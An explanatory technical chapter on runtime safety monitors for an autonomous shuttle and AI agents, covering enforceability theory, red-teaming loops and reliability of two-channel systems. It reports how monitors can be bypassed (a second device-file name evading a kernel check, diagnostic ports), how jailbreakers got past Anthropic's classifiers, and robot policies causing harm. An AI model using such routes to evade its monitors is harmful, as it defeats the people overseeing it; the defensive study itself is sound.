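Schneider uses security automata to specify enforceable rules. A security automaton has a set of states $Q$, some of them initial, a set of input symbols $I$, and a transition function $\delta: Q \times I \to 2^Q$, which gives the possible next states for each state and input. The automaton reads each step before the system takes it. If a transition exists, the step goes ahead and the automaton updates its state; otherwise, the mechanism stops the system.

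Suppose that after a door-open signal the shuttle may not drive until a sensor confirms that the door is closed. A "drive command" here is any command to accelerate or hold speed. Two states are enough, and the automaton starts in "Ready":

| State | Door-open signal | Door confirmed closed | Drive command | Brake command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Go to Waiting | Stay in Ready | Stay in Ready | Stay in Ready |
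| Waiting | Stay in Waiting | Go to Ready | No transition | Stay in Waiting |

If the door opens and the policy then outputs a drive command, the automaton has no transition for that command, so the selector sends a brake command instead. Schneider's basic mechanism would terminate the program here, but he does not consider substituting an acceptable step to be materially different.

The rule restricts commands, and the shuttle can move without a command. If the door opens while the shuttle is travelling at 8 metres per second, the shuttle needs 8 metres to stop even if the brakes act at once. To prevent motion with an open door, the monitor must also block the door release until the wheels have stopped.

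A monitor needs very little memory to check rules like this. *Agentproof* (2026), which checks the workflows of software agents, found that all 15 practical safety policies in its evaluation were safety properties that small automata could monitor. The sample is small and includes no policies for moving machines, but it suggests that engineers can express many useful prohibitions in this form.

### Arrival and deadlines

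The requirement "the shuttle eventually arrives" fails the third condition. A shuttle stuck behind a parked van has not violated the requirement, however long it has been there, because the van may still leave. Computer scientists call such a requirement a liveness property, which means that every finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies it.

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that illustrates the difference. The language model GPT-4o-mini had to find routes on small grid maps. The experiment used ten random maps of each size and tested them ten times. Without a monitor, the model succeeded in 90% of cases on 3×3 maps, 70% on 5×5 and 10% on 7×7. When a monitor rejected every move off the road and told the model to plan again, success rose to 100% on all three sizes. But the monitor enforced only the rule about staying on the road, which a planner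 could obey forever by going back and forth between two road squares. Reaching the destination therefore depended on how the model responded to the feedback, and another model might not have reached it.

A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The shuttle arrives within 30 minutes" is irreversibly violated if the shuttle has not arrived when the 30 minutes end. But the monitor cannot enforce this deadline by stopping the shuttle, because time keeps passing. Schneider points out that whether a monitor can enforce a limit on delay depends on how the rule measures the delay. If the shuttle must report its position at least once every 100 drive commands, the monitor can block the next drive command until the report has gone out, but blocking commands cannot enforce a rule that requires a report every ten seconds.

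The monitor can still meet a ten-second deadline by sending the report itself. Similarly, it can enforce "brake within 0.2 seconds of the last valid lidar frame" if it has its own clock and can command the brakes. But it cannot make the shuttle arrive, so engineers can only replace the arrival requirement with one the monitor can meet, such as calling an operator if the shuttle has not arrived after 30 minutes.

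### Monitors that hold actions back

Ligatti and colleagues proved that a monitor can enforce more than safety properties if it can suppress actions and insert others. They model such a monitor as an edit automaton. It pretends to accept a series of actions, holds them back, and releases them once the series as a whole is acceptable. In this way it can enforce any renewal property, provided that a program can decide which finite runs are acceptable and that a run with no actions is acceptable. A property is a renewal property if

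$$\forall \sigma \in A^\omega:\ \hat P(\sigma) \iff \{\sigma' \preceq \sigma \mid \hat P(\sigma')\}\ \text{is infinite}$$

Here $A^\omega$ is the set of infinite runs, and $\sigma' \preceq \sigma$ means that $\sigma'$ is a finite beginning of $\sigma$. Under a renewal property, an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable. Renewal properties include all safety properties and some non-safety properties.

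A map update may reach the shuttle in several messages. A half-updated map is unacceptable, so a monitor that can only stop actions would have to refuse the first message. An edit automaton stores the messages until the last one arrives and then releases them together. If the last one never arrives, the shuttle keeps its old map.

Even an edit automaton cannot enforce "every passenger who boards eventually gets off", because on a busy route an acceptable run may never reach a moment when everyone who boarded has left.

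Holding back actions works only if nothing outside the monitor has to react to them in the meantime. Ligatti and colleagues note, for example, that a monitor cannot pretend to have sent an email and then wait for the reply. An action may also have a different effect if it comes later, they add. Both limits apply to steering, since the policy needs to observe the result of each command, and a command delayed by two seconds takes effect when the shuttle is 16 metres further on.

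*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) examines this case for software agents that send emails and transfer money. A monitor that must decide before each irreversible action, and may not interfere with acceptable runs, can enforce only safety properties. It cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it cannot reverse a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment may interfere with a run in which the confirmation would have followed. Ray also proves that letting the monitor replace actions does not enlarge the set of properties it can enforce. This suggests that a filter that modifies the shuttle's commands can interfere less than one that blocks them, but does not offer a new kind of guarantee.

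Ray's proof assumes that blocking an action leaves the outside world unchanged. This is reasonable for sending an email but not for a steering command on a moving shuttle.

### What the monitor can prevent

Schneider's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, as the deadline in seconds shows. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) gives conditions that are both, by separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. A monitor can control the shuttle's throttle command, but it can only observe a pedestrian's step or the tick of a clock.

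A monitor can enforce the rule "After a failed login, allow no login for three time units" by counting clock ticks and blocking logins until three have passed. It cannot enforce "Deliver within three time units of a request", because a clock tick completes the violation and the monitor cannot block ticks.

The general condition is

$$\forall \sigma \in U:\ \sigma \notin P \Rightarrow \exists i:\ \sigma^{<i} \notin \Sigma^* \cdot O\ \wedge\ \forall \tau \in \Sigma^\infty:\ \sigma^{<i}\tau \notin P \cap U$$

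where $P$ contains the acceptable runs, $U$ the runs that can occur at all, $\Sigma$ all actions and $O$ those that are only observable. $\Sigma^*$ and $\Sigma^\infty$ are the finite sequences and all sequences of actions, and $\sigma^{<i}$ is the first $i$ actions of $\sigma$. Every violating run must have a beginning that rules out any acceptable continuation and does not end with an action that the monitor can only observe. Basin and colleagues prove that a policy is enforceable if and only if it meets this condition, a program can decide which finite beginnings are acceptable, and a run with no actions is acceptable.

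If a rule is written as a finite automaton, a program can check whether a monitor can enforce it and, if so, construct the monitor from the rule. No program can decide enforceability for every rule written as a pushdown automaton, which has an unlimited stack of memory.

A monitor cannot enforce "the shuttle never hits a pedestrian", because someone may step out 5 metres ahead, too late for the shuttle to stop. It can enforce "the monitor never passes a drive command when the measured clear road is shorter than the required distance", because every violation ends with a command that the monitor could have blocked. This rule prevents collisions only if pedestrians don't step out too close for the shuttle to stop.

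A later paper on data-protection law, *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), also distinguishes between actions that a monitor can suppress and actions that it can cause. Engineers might assign these abilities to the shuttle's monitor as follows:

| Event | Observe | Suppress | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive command | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brake command | Yes | No | Yes |
| Door release | Yes | Yes | No |
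| Clock tick | Yes | No | No |
| Passenger pulls the emergency door handle | Yes | No | No |
| Pedestrian steps onto the road | If the sensors detect it | No | No |

The last row departs from the theory, because Basin and colleagues assume that the monitor can observe every action that the policy mentions.

### The guarantee and its conditions

A monitor's guarantee is therefore conditional. If the state estimate stays within its error bound ($E$), the model of the machine and its surroundings holds ($M$), every command passes through the monitor ($C$) and the fallback works ($F$), then the specified violation $V$ does not occur:

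$$E \wedge M \wedge C \wedge F \Rightarrow \neg V$$

If one of the conditions fails, the shuttle may still avoid the violation, but it is no longer guaranteed to. Guarantees for software agents are also conditional. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) claims that forbidden actions cannot execute if the monitor mediates every action and receives accurate observations.

Engineers can test the error bound of a lidar by comparing its distances with surveyed ones. A bound is much harder to establish for a neural network that decides whether a shape is a person, because missing a pedestrian is not an error that can be measured as a distance. Tests in rain or low sun can show how often the network errs, but not that it stays within a bound. Ray makes the same distinction for software. A program can add up payments exactly, but it must rely on a fallible judge to decide whether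 an email contains personal information, and the proof assumes that the judge's answers are right.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) states that a safety proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) derive monitors that test the model during operation by checking whether it could have produced the latest change in the measurements. If the model assumes that the shuttle brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the shuttle's speed should fall by 0.4 metres per second in each tenth of a second of full braking. A fall of only 0.2 metres per second shows that the assumption is wrong.

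But the monitor can detect this only after the shuttle brakes. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback can recover from a bad command, because the monitor replaces the command before it takes effect. A departure from the model, however, can be detected only through its physical effects. Their second theorem covers a fallback that intervenes when the departure begins, but a real monitor detects the departure later, and on a wet road the shuttle may by then be too close to stop in time.

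Mitsch and Platzer deal with smaller deviations by building a bounded disturbance into the model, so that the proof covers every braking force within a given range. The range must include braking on wet roads, so the shuttle has to keep longer distances or drive more slowly. The range should also account for the learned policy, which may combine full steering with hard braking. Tyres behave differently under that combination, and engineers often fit models to ordinary driving, so tests of the model should include such commands.

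Tests of the fallback should start at the edge of the recoverable set. A cautious shuttle rarely reaches that edge in ordinary traffic, but a policy that has learned to use small gaps may reach it every day.

### A test of access to the actuators

In the *Governable AI* design, a rule-enforcing module sits between the AI system and the actuators. Wang and colleagues tested whether another program could bypass it. Their controller ran Linux, where programs access a device by opening a file that represents it. They added a check to the Linux kernel that lets only the module's process open the actuator file. When a process named "malicious_ai" tried to open the file for reading and writing, the kernel blocked the attempt, which appeared in the system log.

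The test shows that the check was active and blocked that process from that file. This is useful to know because a configuration mistake could have let the process through. But the test tried only one path to the actuators, so it does not show complete mediation, which requires every path to pass through the monitor.

The published code restricts access to a file only if its name matches "secure_ctrl", so a program with administrator rights might also get around this check by creating a second file for the same device under a different name. Wang and colleagues write that the check works regardless of administrator rights, but they don't report testing it this way. They also exclude physical attacks, so their experiment doesn't cover attacks through a diagnostic port or a spare connector on the brake controller.

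More attempts would strengthen the evidence but still leave it incomplete. Engineers need a list of everything that can send commands to the actuators, and a reason to believe that nothing is missing from it. If the selector is the only component with a cable to the shuttle's motor, brakes and steering, an inspector can confirm this by tracing the cables. On a general-purpose computer, the list would include every program with sufficient permissions and much of the operating system.

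The command that reaches the actuators must also be the one the monitor checked. Wu and colleagues address this by tying each permission to one exact action and allowing only one use. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same permission at once, and exactly one succeeded. On the shuttle, such a permission could prevent an accepted steering command from taking effect twice. Wu and colleagues state that their scheme alone does not establish that the evidence is true or that execution is faithful.

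### Correct code and the right rule

The door automaton has two states and four kinds of input, so an engineer can check all eight cases and prove that the code implements the table. Suppose a passenger's bag strap is caught in the door and is too thin for the sensor to detect. The sensor reports that the door is closed, the automaton returns to "Ready", and the shuttle drags the passenger along. This can happen even though the code is correct, because the rule does not cover the hazard.

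The formal proof in *Governable AI* also depends on the rule. One of its premises is that some set of rules $r$ makes every corrected command acceptable in any state $s$:

$$\exists r \in R\ \ \forall c \in C:\ \text{rectify}(c, r, s) \in \text{Acceptable}(s)$$

Here $R$ contains the possible sets of rules, $C$ contains the possible commands, and "rectify" is the correction that the module applies. Wang and colleagues conclude that the module sends only acceptable commands. They prove, from assumptions about digital signatures, that the running module and its rules are the ones that people signed. They only assume that the signed rules prevent harm, and they place the completeness of the rules outside the scope of their paper.

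Schneider described the same problem in terms of the automaton's inputs. A rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the input "Send" covers every way to send a message, including any that may be deep inside the system. For the shuttle, "drive command" must also cover releasing the brakes on a slope.

He recommends deriving consequences from the formal rule, running it through scenarios and building prototypes. Existing software can search an automaton for any sequence in which the shuttle receives a drive command between the door-open signal and the confirmation. But it cannot find a strap trapped in the door, because no input of the automaton represents one. Someone who knows how passengers get hurt has to think of that hazard before the engineers can add a sensor to the door seal and a new input to the rule.

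## Attacking the monitored system and repairing what fails

Engineers can discover a hazard like the trapped strap before a passenger does if they set out to make the shuttle fail. Security specialists call this red-teaming. In the hardening loop, engineers attack the monitored system, repair the failures they find, and attack it again. One cycle on the shuttle has seven steps:

1. Fix the operating conditions and the hazards, for example the mapped route in daylight and a collision with anything in the lane.
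2. Generate difficult cases within those conditions, in simulation or on a test track.
3. Reproduce each failure and remove everything from the scene that the failure does not need.
4. Assign the failure to the sensors, the policy, a rule, a threshold, the fallback or the specification.
5. Repair the part at fault.
6. Rerun all earlier cases and measure false alarms in ordinary driving.
7. Test the repaired system with attackers and scenarios that played no part in the repair.

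Without fixed conditions, engineers and testers can argue about whether a crash counts as a failure. If the shuttle hits a bin at midnight, the check that should have kept it off the road at night needs repair, but the policy may not. The test cases must also be ones in which a good system could avoid a crash. If a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead, the shuttle will hit them whatever the monitor does, so testers would learn nothing about the monitor from such runs.

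### Searching for failures

Random testing finds common failures quickly, but a monitored system should fail rarely. Falsification speeds up the search by giving each run a score, called its robustness, that measures how far the run was from violating the specification. A search program then looks for the case with the lowest score. For the shuttle's clearance, a suitable score is

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le T} \left( c(t) - \frac{v(t)^2}{2a} - m \right)$$

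where $c(t)$ is the true length of clear road at time $t$, $T$ is the length of the run, and $v$, $a$ and $m$ are the speed, deceleration and margin from the stopping-distance check. The expression in brackets is the distance left over after braking, the same quantity as in the barrier function. If $\rho$ is positive, the shuttle had room at every moment to brake to a stop with more than a metre to spare.

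In the earlier example of the busy processor, an on-time decision left the shuttle 1.1 metres short of the obstacle, so $\rho$ was 0.1 metres. A delay of 0.2 seconds lowered $\rho$ to −1.5 metres, and the shuttle hit the obstacle. The score lets the program identify the on-time run as a near miss and try small changes to it, whereas a pass-or-fail test would record only a success. The program must take $c(t)$ from the simulator's record of positions. If it used the lidar's readings, a run with a frozen frame could get a good score even though it ended in a collision.

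Cross-entropy sampling is one way to choose the next cases. The program draws cases from a probability distribution, keeps those with the lowest scores and shifts the distribution towards them. According to *VERIFAI* (2019), a paper on a toolkit for such searches, samplers that learn from earlier results efficiently produce similar failures, while samplers that ignore those results are better at producing varied ones.

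The score is less useful when failures are abrupt. If a camera network recognises a pedestrian in one scene and misses her in a nearly identical one, $\rho$ may drop from 3 to −9 metres with no intermediate values to guide the search. The score also measures only missed hazards, so engineers have to measure false alarms separately.

Falsification may also return a failure that is possible but extremely unlikely. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. Engineers assign probabilities to the disturbances $x_t$ at each step, such as sensor errors or a pedestrian's changes of pace. A search program, often one that uses reinforcement learning, then solves

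$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in a failure}$$

Suppose a single lidar error of five standard deviations would cause a collision, and so would five errors of one standard deviation in a row. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the five small errors are about 22,000 times as likely as one large error and four perfect readings. The search would therefore return the small errors, and engineers would repair that weakness first. This ranking is only as accurate as the assumed probabilities, and it does not apply to an adversary.

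Both methods vary only what someone has built into the simulator. Human red teams can try things that nobody thought to include, such as getting a bag caught in the door. Engineers can also have a language model write new attacks from descriptions of known ones. This is cheaper than hiring people, but the attacks tend to stay closer to known ones.

### From a failure to its cause

To repair a failure, engineers first have to reproduce it. They store the sensor data, the software version and the random seed of each run, because a policy that samples its actions may fail in a scene only some of the time. If the shuttle fails in 10% of the runs of one scene, it has a 35% chance of passing ten runs in a row without any repair.

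*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) shows how to trace such failures to their cause. The system, Boeing's experimental TaxiNet, steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from a camera image, and a handwritten controller uses the estimate to steer towards the centreline.

In each simulated test, the aircraft started up to 8 metres to the side of the centreline. It had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line and then had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. The researchers varied its position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. TaxiNet succeeded in 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%.

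Plots of the scores revealed several problems. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the markings. Its failures on clear afternoons were harder to explain, because the images were bright and sharp. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow moved across the image during those hours, and that clouds made it much fainter. To test whether the shadow was the cause, they switched off shadows in the simulator, and the irregular afternoon failures disappeared.

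They then replaced the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position and repeated the failed runs. Every run succeeded, so the network had caused all the failures. Engineers can make the same substitution in the shuttle. If the shuttle stops in time when the monitor receives true distances, the fault is in the sensors or the software that processes their data. If it still fails, the rule, its limits or the fallback may be wrong. If every part meets its specification but a passenger still gets hurt, the engineers have to change the specification.

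When a system is attacked, the part that visibly fails may not be the part that needs repair. Liu and colleagues therefore classify an attack by the first trust boundary the attacker crosses, not by its physical effect. If a robot treats text on a sign as an instruction and then moves dangerously, a tighter limit on its movements might stop that one action, but the robot would still obey signs.

### One cycle on the shuttle

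Suppose the shuttle's monitor uses the nearest object that reflects at least 20 laser pulses back to the lidar to calculate the length of clear road. The engineers chose 20 so that the shuttle would ignore raindrops and falling leaves. The search program varies the objects in the lane, their colour, the weather and the traffic, and the score falls as the objects get darker. In the worst run, the shuttle hits a black bin in drizzle with a bus alongside, and $\rho$ is −1.6 metres.

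The engineers repeat the run without the bus and then without the drizzle, and the shuttle still hits the black bin. It stops in time for a white bin, so they have reduced the failure to a black bin on a dry, empty road. When they give the monitor the true distance, the shuttle also stops in time, so the stopping-distance rule and the fallback are not at fault. The raw lidar data contain 12 reflections from the bin at 11.4 metres, where the monitor should reject a command to continue, but the threshold discarded them.

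The number of reflections grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance, so the bin produces 20 only when the shuttle is 9 metres away. The shuttle travels another 1.6 metres before the brakes act. That leaves 7.4 metres, but it needs 8 to stop, so it hits the bin at 2.2 metres per second.

The simplest repair is to lower the threshold to 12 reflections, which the bin reaches at 11.6 metres. The shuttle then stops in time, and all the earlier cases still pass. But when the engineers run the new monitor on 200 hours of recorded driving without hazards, it calls for 60 needless stops, compared with 4 before. Most are for clumps of wet leaves and steam from drains. A shuttle running ten hours a day would stop needlessly three times a day instead of once every five days.

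The engineers try again. They lower the threshold further, to 10 reflections, but require them in two successive frames:

| An object counts if it gives | Bin first detectable at | Result with the bin | Needless stops in 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 reflections | 9.0 m | Collision at 2.2 m/s | 4 |
| 12 reflections | 11.6 m | Stops at least 1 m short | 60 |
| 10 reflections in two successive frames | 12.7 m | Stops at least 1 m short | 14 |

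The two-frame rule removes most of the false alarms from leaves, but steam lasts longer than two frames. The shuttle still makes more than three times as many needless stops as it did before the repair. The recordings can't show whether a driver behind would have hit the shuttle during one of these stops.

Testers who know nothing about the bin take over. They hang a thin chain across the entrance to a yard. The chain gives fewer than ten reflections until the shuttle is 6 metres away, and the shuttle drives into it. Lowering the threshold again would bring back the false alarms, so the engineers may have to add another sensor or take the yard off the route.

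### Retraining on the failures found

Engineers often repair a faulty neural network by training it on its failures. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) did this with a network that detects cars in road images. They generated synthetic images by combining 35 road scenes with 36 car models and varying the cars' positions, the brightness and the contrast. An image counted as a failure if fewer than 75% of the network's detections were correct (precision) or if the network detected fewer than 75% of the cars in the image (recall).

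In each round, the researchers searched for failures of the current network and split them into two halves. They added some failures from one half to the training data and kept the other half for testing. The table gives the average precision of the strongest version in each round.

| Network | Ordinary test images | Failures from round 1 | Failures from round 2 | Failures from round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
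| Original | 98.5% | 69.6% | – | – |
| After first repair | 98.8% | 82.0% | 59.2% | – |
| After second repair | 99.0% | 86.5% | 82.2% | 53.1% |
| After third repair | 99.7% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 87.9% |

Each repair helped with the failures it targeted, including on images that the network had not seen in training. But after each of the first two repairs, a new search found another set of failures. Precision on these new sets was low because the researchers selected images on which the network failed, so it does not mean that the network had become worse. The third repair slightly reduced precision on the failures from the first two rounds, a kind of loss that engineers can detect only by rerunning old cases.

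New failures also became harder to find. The three searches took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and the researchers stopped a fourth after more than 50. Dreossi and colleagues describe this increase as an informal measure of growing assurance, but it reflects only one search method, random sampling, within one set of synthetic scenes. In a separate test on the original network, a search guided by a table of earlier errors found 329 failures in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling. An attacker with a better method may therefore need much less time than the researchers did.

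A repair can also overfit to the known failures and make the system worse elsewhere. Fremont and colleagues first retrained TaxiNet on the same number of new, varied images, which raised its success rate from 55% to 82%. They then continued training with additional images of the runway intersection, where it still failed, and the success rate fell to 73%. Adding varied images instead raised it from 82% to 85%.

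Their best version reached 86%. They trained it from scratch with more images of the intersection and the start of the runway, and the aircraft left the runway in only 0.5% of runs. But this version did worse on the rest of the runway than the other retrained versions, and the aircraft still strayed several metres from the centreline at the intersection. Fremont and colleagues say the 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

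### A guard trained on a robot's failures

Engineers can also leave the policy as it is and use its failures to train a monitor. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for a robot arm. They ran six vision-language-action policies on household tasks in simulation. They added a hazard, such as a knife or a fragile object, to each scene, but made sure the robot could still complete its task safely. They left the instruction unchanged, and an automated search adjusted the scene up to ten times.

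The six policies caused the harm the search targeted in 64.9% to 95.5% of trials. The researchers had searched for scenes that would cause failures, so these figures do not measure how often the robots would cause harm in ordinary use. Averaged over the six policies, the robot both completed its task and caused the harm in half of all trials, so a test of task success reveals little about safety.

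The policies that were better at ordinary tasks tended to cause harm more often. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of its ordinary tasks and caused harm in 90.5% of the trials with hazards, while the older OpenVLA completed 76.5% and caused harm in 64.9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that following instructions better may also make unsafe behaviour more likely. When they repeated some of the tests with a real robot arm, it behaved unsafely in more than 80% of trials.

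The researchers then used the failures to train a guard for one of the policies, $\pi_0$. The guard is a small neural network that reads the policy's internal features at each step, calculates a risk score and stops the arm when the score passes a threshold. Its data consisted of 400 unsafe runs and 400 safe ones. Half of the safe runs included a hazard that the robot had avoided, so the guard could not simply learn to stop whenever a knife was present. The researchers kept all runs from two of the ten tasks out of the training data:

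| | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without the guard | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Harm with the guard | 31.4% | 46.7% |
| Loss of success on ordinary tasks | 4.1 points | 10.0 points |

The guard prevented about two thirds of the harm on familiar tasks and about half on new ones, where it also disrupted ordinary work more than twice as much. Testing only familiar tasks would have overestimated the protection and underestimated the false alarms. Even the new tasks came from the same benchmark, and the hazards from the same search method. A search that targeted the policy and guard together would be a harder test, because it could look for harm that the guard does not recognise.

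### Attackers who adapt

Developers of language models have tested their monitors against many people who adapt their attacks. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, uses classifiers to block dangerous information about subjects such as chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trains them. Engineers write rules about what content to allow and block, and language models use the rules to generate training examples. Another model adds new attacks based on known ones.

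Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that makes the model answer nearly all forbidden questions in a field. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions. No jailbreak they reported got the model to answer all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product.

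One reported attack had seemed to succeed, but the researchers found that the classifier had detected the harmful answer. A programming error had let the user receive up to 128 more tokens (pieces of words) after the alarm, and retraining the classifier would not have fixed it. The equivalent in the shuttle would be a selector that keeps sending the policy's commands after the monitor has rejected them.

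Anthropic then developed a version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unguarded model and needed 23.7% more computing. In automated tests, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web page about the research, reports that the company also invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. The classifiers withstood the attacks for five days. In the last two, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

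The participants had an advantage over real attackers, because an automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough to count. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have responded to the attacks. Even so, a result of 4.4% on a fixed set of attacks had not ruled out a strategy that worked on every question, and an attacker needs to find only one such strategy.

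*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next repairs. Further attacks had got past the older system because one of its classifiers judged the model's answer without seeing the user's question. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads both, but this increased the computation needed by half. They then put a less compute-intensive classifier in front, so that the combined classifier examined only suspicious conversations. In the final system, the first check uses the guarded model's internal features and adds almost no computation.

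The table shows what attackers found in each system. A high-risk failure is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table gives the amount of computation relative to the older system, not to an unguarded model.

| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk failures | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
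|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in compute is large and easy to measure, but the improvement in security is less certain. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk failures on average. If failures occurred independently, there would still be a 12% chance of one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the older system's refusal rate was only 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison.

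The result also depended on who attacked the system. Participants in Anthropic's reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Programme participants also found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system.

A refusal rate that is excellent for a chatbot would be far too high for the shuttle. The shuttle's monitor checks 36,000 commands an hour, so if it wrongly rejected 0.05% of them, it would interrupt the policy 18 times an hour.

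### What the loop yields

After several cycles, engineers have repaired the failures they know about and collected a regression suite, a set of old cases that they rerun after every change. The suite is most informative while the policy stays the same. Zhang and colleagues found that scenes adjusted to make one robot policy fail also caused more failures in others, but generally had the strongest effect on the policy they were adjusted for. If the shuttle gets a new policy and passes every old case, the cases may no longer be close to the new policy's weak points. Engineers should then use them as starting points for a new search.

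The loop also produces a record of weaknesses, which is useful even when a repair fails. Dreossi and colleagues found that their network missed white cars driving away on forest roads, and an operator could respond by keeping the vehicle off those roads. But if a weakness is missing from the record, that may mean only that nobody tested for it. Robots' long-term memory, for example, has received little study, although Liu and colleagues warn that it can turn a brief attack into a lasting one, which testers would miss if they reset the robot after every run.

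Engineers can test all eight cases of the door automaton, but they cannot list every scene the shuttle may meet, so even many cycles of attack and repair do not prove it safe. The cases that a search selects are not a sample of ordinary driving, so a suite without failures gives no direct estimate of how often the shuttle will fail in service. Each repair changes the system, so engineers have to verify it again before they can rely on earlier results.

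Some repairs remove a whole class of failures. If testers send brake commands through the shuttle's diagnostic port, engineers could train a classifier to recognise those commands, but an attacker could then try to disguise them. If the engineers instead disconnect the port from the brakes, no command sent through it can reach the brakes, even one that no tester has tried.

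## How much reliability a monitor adds

Suppose the shuttle's policy fails to stop for one obstacle in 1,000, and the monitor fails to intervene for one in 1,000. These failures usually aren't independent, so we can't simply multiply the two rates and conclude that the shuttle will hit only one obstacle in a million.

### Situations that are hard for both

Reliability engineers call each occasion on which a safety system has to act a demand. For the shuttle, every obstacle in its lane is a demand. The policy and the monitor are two channels, A and B, and if the fallback works, a collision happens only when both fail. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give an expression from earlier work by Littlewood and Miller for the probability that both channels fail on a randomly selected demand:

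$$P(\text{both fail}) = \text{pfd}_A \times \text{pfd}_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

A channel's pfd is its probability of failure on demand. The difficulty $\theta_A$ of a demand is the probability that a program developed by the same process as channel A would fail on it, and $\theta_B$ is the same probability for channel B's process. The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for one channel also tend to be hard for the other.

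Suppose 1% of obstacles appear against a low sun. The policy and the monitor each fail on a tenth of these, independently of one another, and on no others. Each then fails on one obstacle in 1,000, but both fail on 1% × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 10,000. The product in the formula contributes 0.000001 and the covariance 0.000099. The monitor still prevents nine tenths of the collisions the policy would cause alone, but there are 100 times as many collisions as you would expect from multiplying the two failure rates.

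The covariance can also be negative. If the monitor used lidar and failed only in heavy rain, when there is no low sun to blind the policy's cameras, the two would never fail together.

Developing a monitor separately from the policy does not guarantee that the two fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, as Butler and Finelli (1993) report in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. Versions failed together so much more often than independence would predict that Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level. A shuttle's policy and monitor may share more than those programs did, such as a camera, a map or training recordings.

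Tests cannot rule out a small covariance either. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, the programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years still has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

### A monitor that may be free of faults

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance for monitors that are simple enough. Their work began with the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of errors, so the requirement was at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The secondary channel is hard-wired and does much less, so it might contain no design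 faults.

They call a channel "perfect" if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. An assessor cannot be certain that a channel is perfect, but can assign a probability to it. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the first channel fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the second channel is imperfect. The proof has three steps:

1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B would have prevented the failure.
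2. An imperfect B might still work on this demand. The proof makes the pessimistic assumption that it fails whenever A does.
3. Whether B contains a fault does not depend on which demand comes next. If $p_A$ is known, learning that B is imperfect therefore does not change the probability that A fails on that demand.

So the two probabilities can be multiplied after all:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(A \text{ fails} \mid B \text{ imperfect}) \times P(B \text{ imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B$$

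If the policy fails on one demand in 1,000 and the monitor has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. This bound holds even in low sun, because step 2 assumes the worst possible overlap between the failures.

Adding a monitor with known faults does not improve the bound. The monitor that fails in low sun is certainly imperfect, so $p_B$ is 1 and the bound is 1 in 1,000, the same as for the policy alone. The true probability of failure in that example was 1 in 10,000, but the engineers would need the covariance to show it.

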